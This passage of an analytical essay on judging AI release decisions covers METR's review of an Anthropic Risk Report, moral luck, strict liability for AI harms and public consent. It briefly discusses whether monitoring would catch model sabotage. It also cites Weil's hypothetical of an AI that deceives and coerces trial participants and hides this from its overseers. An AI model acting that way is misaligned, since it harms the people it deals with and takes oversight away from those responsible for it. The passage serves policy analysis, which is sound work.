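METR had much better access for the November review and a related study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, but it did not use the unreleased models itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety research and making models more capable.

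Most of METR's team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's own index of test results, METR's main estimate was 1.9 times, and other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. The study used data from after July, so it cannot settle whether the models had crossed the threshold when Anthropic wrote its report.

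Readers cannot check much of this because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged the problem but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a plausible reason to keep some of the evidence secret, since helping rivals speed up could be dangerous. But the public report also left out the sentence admitting that the company might already have passed two. His argument is weaker there, because that sentence would have told competitors very little.

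| Item | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Partly met | Outside tests supported the view that the models had limited abilities, but METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk |
| Objections | Partly met | Anthropic let METR publish its criticism, but only after the report was out, and outsiders cannot see how staff objections fared |
| Options | Not knowable from outside | The public record does not show which restrictions on Model 2 the managers compared |
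| Rule | Partly met | The doubling threshold is clear, but Anthropic treated a plausible crossing as no crossing |
| Power to refuse | Not knowable from outside | Anthropic reviews models before staff use them, but outsiders cannot tell what finding would have kept Model 2 out of use |

### Why a right conclusion with weak support is the clearest test

GPT-4o's process and result were both poor, so a reviewer who looked only at the result would have reached much the same verdict. The Risk Report's process was also flawed, but a reviewer who judged by results would find nothing to criticise, because METR agreed with the conclusion and nobody has reported a catastrophe. Only a review of the process would show that Anthropic's evidence did not justify its confidence. No accident has happened to make the flaws look obvious in hindsight.

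Anthropic's methods can deserve criticism even when they lead to the right answer, because it will use similar methods on its next models, and those methods need to reveal a high risk if there is one. Suppose a reader starts out 90 per cent sure that the risk is low. If Anthropic's methods would produce a finding of low risk in 95 per cent of cases when the risk is low, but also in 70 per cent of cases when it is high, that finding should make the reader only 92 per cent sure. If they would produce it in just 10 per cent of the high-risk cases, the same finding could make the reader 99 per cent sure.

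Anthropic had received this kind of criticism before. In its review of the February report, METR agreed with the conclusion about automated research, but only because better evidence had appeared since. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, so Anthropic had been right partly because of facts it had not established. Among other things, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

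Nobody yet knows how to rule out misalignment with confidence, which is a good reason not to blame Anthropic's researchers for failing to do it. Someone could also object that METR therefore asks too much, but the company could still have made a more modest claim. It could have said that its models were probably too limited to cause a catastrophe and that it did not know whether its monitoring would stop a more capable model. METR's review suggests that the evidence would have supported this.

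No one knows for certain that the conclusion was right, either. METR gave its best guess, and its October review relied on Anthropic's own account of its models. If METR and Anthropic were wrong in the same way, their agreement would be little evidence that the conclusion was right.

METR also thought the risk was low mainly because of the model's limited ability, and that reason will stop applying as models improve. METR estimates that in the year to October 2026, Anthropic made progress that would have taken about two years at its earlier pace. The company publishes a new Risk Report every three to six months, so a future report may cover a model capable enough to carry out the sabotage. Reviewers of that report should set aside every argument from limited ability and check whether the evidence about monitoring and training is strong enough on its own.

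## Whether a sound process is enough when others bear the risk

Suppose RobotCorp does everything on the checklist before it deploys its coding agent, and has people check all safety-critical code. Eight months later, the agent writes a flaw that the checkers miss, and a robot crushes a worker's hand. RobotCorp's good process mostly settles whether the decision to deploy was reasonable, but it may not settle whether anyone is to blame or who should pay for her injury.

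### Choosing an option that is certainly not the best

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor, Jill, who has three drugs for her patient John. One is safe but imperfect. Of the other two, one would cure him completely and one would kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, gives the results these values:

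| Choice | Possible results | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Safe drug | A cure with uncomfortable side effects (75) | 75 |
| Either risky drug | A complete cure (100) or death (−100) | 0 |
| No treatment | John stays ill (−50) | −50 |

Jill should prescribe the safe drug, although she knows that one of the others would do John more good. Gambling on one of them would make sense only if she were more than 87.5 per cent sure which drug was the cure. If she gambled at even odds and John recovered completely, her choice would still have been unreasonable.

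A staged release can be the same kind of choice. In the earlier example of a coding agent that could help criminals, if we ignore detectable misuse, staged release is second best in hindsight whether or not severe misuse follows. But it has the highest average score across a wide range of probabilities of severe misuse. If withholding turns out to have been better after an accident, that doesn't mean the board chose badly. The board could have known when it chose that another option would turn out better, without knowing which one.

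This defence assumes that the people deciding could not have learned more. If a test could tell Jill which drug was the cure, she could score 100 instead of 75, so the test would be worth running if it took fewer than 25 points off her score. If she skipped such a test, she chose sensibly between the drugs but investigated badly.

*Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem* (Heydari Fard, 2018) quotes Jackson's argument that a person who acts has to "use what is available to us at the time". Feldman objects that this makes the task harder, because a real doctor in the United States could prescribe any of at least 24,000 drugs and would need a value and a probability for every possible result of each. That is a good objection to the view that a reasonable decision requires the full calculation, but Jill doesn't need that calculation. At even odds, the safe drug is better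 than the gamble as long as its value is above 0, so she can doubt the figure of 75 and still be confident in her choice.

Heydari Fard objects instead that a choice can be rational on the evidence and still deserve blame. In her example, a woman whose watch has disappeared suspects the one African American in the room because of crime statistics. Such statistics probably do not make the suspicion rational. A better example would be an AI company's board that calculates perfectly but counts only the harm to its shareholders. A reviewer should therefore check whose interests the decision-makers counted as well as how well they reasoned.

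### Whether bad luck can make someone blameworthy

The philosopher Thomas Nagel, in *Moral Luck*, describes a truck driver who has not had his brakes checked recently. If a child runs in front of the truck and is killed, the driver will blame himself for the death, but if no child ever does, he has only a little negligence to blame himself for, although he was equally negligent in both cases. Nagel calls it moral luck when we judge people for things that depend heavily on factors beyond their control.

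Nagel thinks that a driver who was entirely without fault would feel terrible but would have no reason to reproach himself. He is harder on people who knowingly gamble, so the driver's case may not clear RobotCorp's board. The Decembrists, who persuaded Russian troops to revolt against the tsar in 1825, would have been heroes if they had won. They lost, and Nagel holds them partly responsible for the terrible punishments their followers suffered. He thinks that however well people make such a decision, a bad outcome can still leave them open to reproach. A company that releases a dangerous model is more like the Decembrists than the faultless driver, because it knowingly relies on a forecast to keep other people safe.

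Bernard Williams imagined a version of the painter Paul Gauguin who leaves his family to pursue his art without knowing whether he will become a great painter. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, Williams used the story to argue that even whether a choice is rationally justified depends partly on luck. If so, Jill's choice of drug would not be fully justified or unjustified until John had taken it.

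Many philosophers reply that we should judge people only for what they can control, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the Control Principle. One of their explanations for why we still blame the unlucky driver more is that we rarely know how careful somebody was, so we treat the harm as evidence. Experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery support this. When people compared two cases that differed only in their outcome, they tended to blame both agents equally. People who saw only one case blamed the agent more if the outcome was worse, almost entirely because they thought that agent had been more negligent. A review panel could apply this finding by writing down what it would have said about the same file if nobody had been hurt.

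Another reply, from Michael Zimmerman, distinguishes how much a person is responsible for from how blameworthy they are. A murderer and someone who shoots to kill but misses can be equally blameworthy, though only the murderer is responsible for a death. On this view, RobotCorp's board is responsible for an injury that a luckier board would not have caused, but its choice was no worse than the luckier board's.

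Critics think these replies prove too much, because luck also affects people's characters and the situations they face. A company that makes accounting software, for example, will never have to decide whether to release a model that could help build a weapon. The philosopher Robert Hartman argues that people who reject some kinds of moral luck but accept others cannot give unfairness as their reason. But a reviewer of a release does not have to measure anyone's overall moral worth. The reviewer should also tell the next board what to do differently, and no board can control its luck. Even Nagel says it seems rational to judge the decision by the probabilities at the time, though he doubts that we could give up our other judgements.

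Luck still changes what people owe. Williams used the term agent-regret for what a driver feels after killing a child through no fault of his own. It differs from a bystander's regret and may include a wish to compensate the family. We would think badly of a driver who shrugged and said his brakes were fine. The philosopher Susan Wolf describes a virtue of taking responsibility for the results of one's actions, even beyond what justice demands. RobotCorp's directors should therefore explain to the injured worker what happened, help her and look for the same flaw in other robots. If they refuse, they deserve blame for refusing, even if they made the original decision well.

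### Why careful firms might still have to pay

If a court found that RobotCorp had taken reasonable care, the worker would bear the loss under negligence law, unless she had insurance or could claim workers' compensation. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If the tiger bites off a neighbour's hand, the owner has to pay, however strong the fence was. US courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create serious risks even when people are careful.

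Nagel thought strict liability might be useful in law but seemed irrational as a moral position. That makes sense if the payment is not a punishment. Someone has to pay for the crushed hand, and the worker has a stronger claim to be spared that cost than the firm, which took the risk and hoped to profit from it.

The legal economist Steven Shavell gave another reason, about incentives. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains his distinction between care and activity. For drivers, care is how cautiously they drive each mile, and activity is how many miles they drive. Negligence law gives people a reason to be careful, but once they are careful enough, it gives them no reason to do less of something that is still dangerous.

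Suppose the supplier of RobotCorp's coding agent has taken every reasonable precaution. Each factory that uses the agent earns the supplier $100,000 but still causes $150,000 of injuries on average. Under negligence, the supplier pays nothing for these injuries and sells to every factory that wants the agent. Under strict liability, it must pay for them and would lose $50,000 on each sale, so it stops selling to such factories until it finds a safer method. It can still sell to factories where the average harm is below $100,000.

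In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposals, Weil notes that current US law does not treat declining to deploy an AI system as a reasonable precaution. A court applying negligence law could therefore ask whether the developer should have run another test, but not whether it should have kept the model off the market. Strict liability makes the developer consider whether to deploy at all. It also gives the developer a reason to look for new safety methods, whereas negligence law mostly requires established ones.

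Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that many victims already have health insurance. If developers insure the same injuries again and raise prices to cover it, the people the law protects could lose more than they gain from the extra safety. This objection is serious for common injuries to a product's own customers, but weaker for people who never buy the product, and weaker still for a catastrophe that would overwhelm ordinary insurers.

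### When the damage exceeds what a firm can pay

Strict liability is a much weaker deterrent when a firm could never pay for the harm. Suppose a release has a 0.2 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage to other people, and the developer has $20 billion. The average damage is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. The developer can lose at most $20 billion, so its own average loss is 0.002 × $20 billion, or $40 million. If the release would earn $100 million, the developer gains on average, even though the average damage is 20 times what the release would earn.

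The developer also has too little reason to make the release safer. A precaution that halved the risk would save the public $1 billion on average but the developer only $20 million. The developer would therefore spend at most $20 million on it, and would spend the same amount to prevent a $20 billion disaster as a $1 trillion one.

Trout reports that studies of environmental liability have found strong evidence of this problem, and that compulsory insurance can help. An insurer that covered the first $20 billion of damage would charge at least $40 million for the risk in this example, or less if the developer reduced that risk. The developer would then pay for part of the danger every year instead of only after a disaster. But Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, which would leave 98 per cent of the damage in the example uninsured.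 Some insurers have also been moving away from covering AI at all, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, came to doubt that inability to pay is the industry's main problem. In 2025, Alphabet and Microsoft could easily have survived a $20 billion bill, though many start-ups could not have. Trout also doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, and thinks the race for market share distorts their decisions at least as much. That is a guess about two people, but it is a good reason not to expect too much from liability alone. The largest developers have become much richer since 2025, but a company's shares would probably collapse after a catastrophe, just when victims needed the money.

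### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making developers pay for uninsurable risks before a catastrophe happens. Courts would award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when an AI system caused harm in a way that suggested it could easily have caused far more.

In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system struggles to recruit people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. The court finds that deploying a system like this carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages.

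The company would have to pay even if it had deliberated carefully, because the payment depends on the risk it created, not on how badly it behaved. US courts would find this hard to accept. They normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards many times larger than the compensation, and this award would be 200 times the compensation. They also have no precedent for basing the award on harm that never happened. Weil believes courts could change these rules but thinks legislatures are more likely to do so.

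A more basic difficulty is that someone has to estimate the 0.2 per cent. If one expert told the jury 0.02 per cent and another 2 per cent, the punitive damages could range from $200 million to $20 billion. Weil replies that regulators need the same estimate, at least implicitly, and have to make it earlier, whereas a jury can learn from how the system failed. That is true, but outcome bias could also lead a jury that knows the system failed to overestimate how dangerous it was.

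Weil admits that the proposal works badly if near misses are unlikely. Suppose only one dangerous deployment in ten leads to a lawsuit over a smaller harm. A $2 billion award would then cost developers an average of $200 million per dangerous deployment. To raise that average to $2 billion, courts would have to award $20 billion, which could bankrupt the same firms that could not pay for a catastrophe.

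Developers might also prevent the near misses without reducing the larger danger. For instance, they could train a model never to deceive trial participants, but the model might still sabotage something more important. Weil would therefore tie the award to how closely the smaller harm was connected to the larger one. A developer's own research into catastrophic risks could also become evidence against the developer. Lawmakers would need to protect honest risk assessments, or let juries assume a higher risk when a company had not investigated.

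Weil was replying to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), who argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that liability should play a smaller part. By Weil's account, they see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly, and they worry that strict liability would hold back innovation and that reckless developers would ignore it. Weil answers that strict liability would discourage only projects whose risks exceeded their benefits. To restrain reckless developers, he would require more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. A company that could not persuade an insurer or raise enough money of its own could not deploy the model.

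Weil has the better argument about incentives, but his opponents are right that liability alone is not enough. He accepts that it does little about a foreign state stealing a model, or about a developer whose published research leads its rivals to take more risks. Lawmakers have mostly chosen other approaches. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that California's SB 53 does not focus on liability for harm, unlike SB 1047, which the governor vetoed a year earlier. The European Commission has also withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive.

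### People who had no say

Even a developer that could pay for every injury would be imposing risks on people who never agreed to them. In a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil notes that developers and their customers get most of the benefits of more capable AI, while third parties who have no choice bear most of the risk. A board could therefore lack the right to impose that risk even if it estimated the risk correctly.

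Some writers would therefore involve the public in the decision. Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, argue that mathematics alone cannot determine what counts as safe, because people affected by a system have different interests and values. They want channels for those people to help set the system's design criteria, and they consider deliberation a goal of AI safety as well as a means of achieving it. *Deciding how to respond* proposes a three-part process for policymakers. Participants agree on the rules, debate what the system would mean for society, and then make a decision for which somebody is accountable.

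A defender of process review could reply that nobody can get everyone's consent. Drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking them, and if every pedestrian had a veto, nobody could drive. A universal veto over AI releases would also let one person block an urgent safety fix. People who would benefit from a model also have no say when a company withholds it. The defender could add that appropriate deliberation can already include the people at risk.

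This reply shows that unanimous consent is too much to ask, but the comparison with driving is weak. Most pedestrians also travel in cars, and they can vote for politicians who set speed limits. Someone who could die in an epidemic started with a model's help may never have used the model or lived in a country that regulates its developer.

How much of a say people should have depends on who they are and whether the company can find them. RobotCorp knows which workers would stand beside the robots, so it can show them the safety argument in plain language, let them choose a representative, and allow them to refuse the work without losing pay. A developer whose model could endanger millions of people cannot ask them all. It would need a legislature or regulator to act for them, perhaps after a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen members of the public hear evidence and make recommendations.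 A company should not choose the public's representatives, since it could pick people who already agree with it.

Public deliberation can also become a formality, so a reviewer should ask whether the participants saw the worrying results and what the company changed in response.

### Risks that no process could justify

Some releases may be wrong however carefully a company deliberates. Nagel accepts that success can justify some gambles, but adds that certain things are "so risky, that no results can make them all right". The EU's AI Act bans uses that it classes as an "unacceptable" risk, including some kinds of social scoring, even if a company documents them thoroughly.

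Fixed prohibitions are most attractive when a mistake would be so large that nobody could compensate the victims or learn from it in time. Even a careful analysis may be wrong. Suppose a company puts the chance that a release will kill millions of people at 1 in 1 million. If 1 in 100 such analyses contains a serious error, and the true chance in those cases is 1 in 1,000, the overall chance is about 1 in 91,000. That is 11 times the company's estimate, and nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Adding detail to the analysis would not help much if the new detail repeated the same error.

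A fixed rule also helps people under pressure. Thiokol's managers would have found it harder to overrule their engineers before Challenger's launch if there had been a minimum temperature that nobody could waive.

The defender's best reply is that prohibitions also come from deliberation, and whoever decides what to ban may get it wrong. A ban on any release with some chance of catastrophe would stop every release, since the chance is never exactly zero. A ban on releases above a set probability of catastrophe would need an estimate that nobody can make under deep uncertainty. Withholding a model can also be dangerous, if the model would have helped defend against an attack.

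These points are good reasons to keep prohibitions few and specific, but not to abandon them. The best acts to prohibit are those a reviewer can recognise without estimating how likely a catastrophe is. For example, a law could forbid a developer from publishing a model's weights if independent tests showed that the model gave beginners substantial help in making a biological weapon. The ban would still depend on a sound process, because someone would have to design and interpret the tests. But the developer could not argue that the expected profits or a rival's plans outweighed the result.

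It also matters who can change the rule, because a company can drop its own commitments, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. A prohibition should therefore come from outside the company, or at least be impossible to change without the agreement of people who gain nothing from the release. Lawmakers could review it on a fixed schedule and lift it if better safeguards became available, but not in the week a company wanted to launch. A reviewer should check for such prohibitions before reading the rest of the file. If one applies, the company should not release the model, even if its tests, records and reasoning are excellent.
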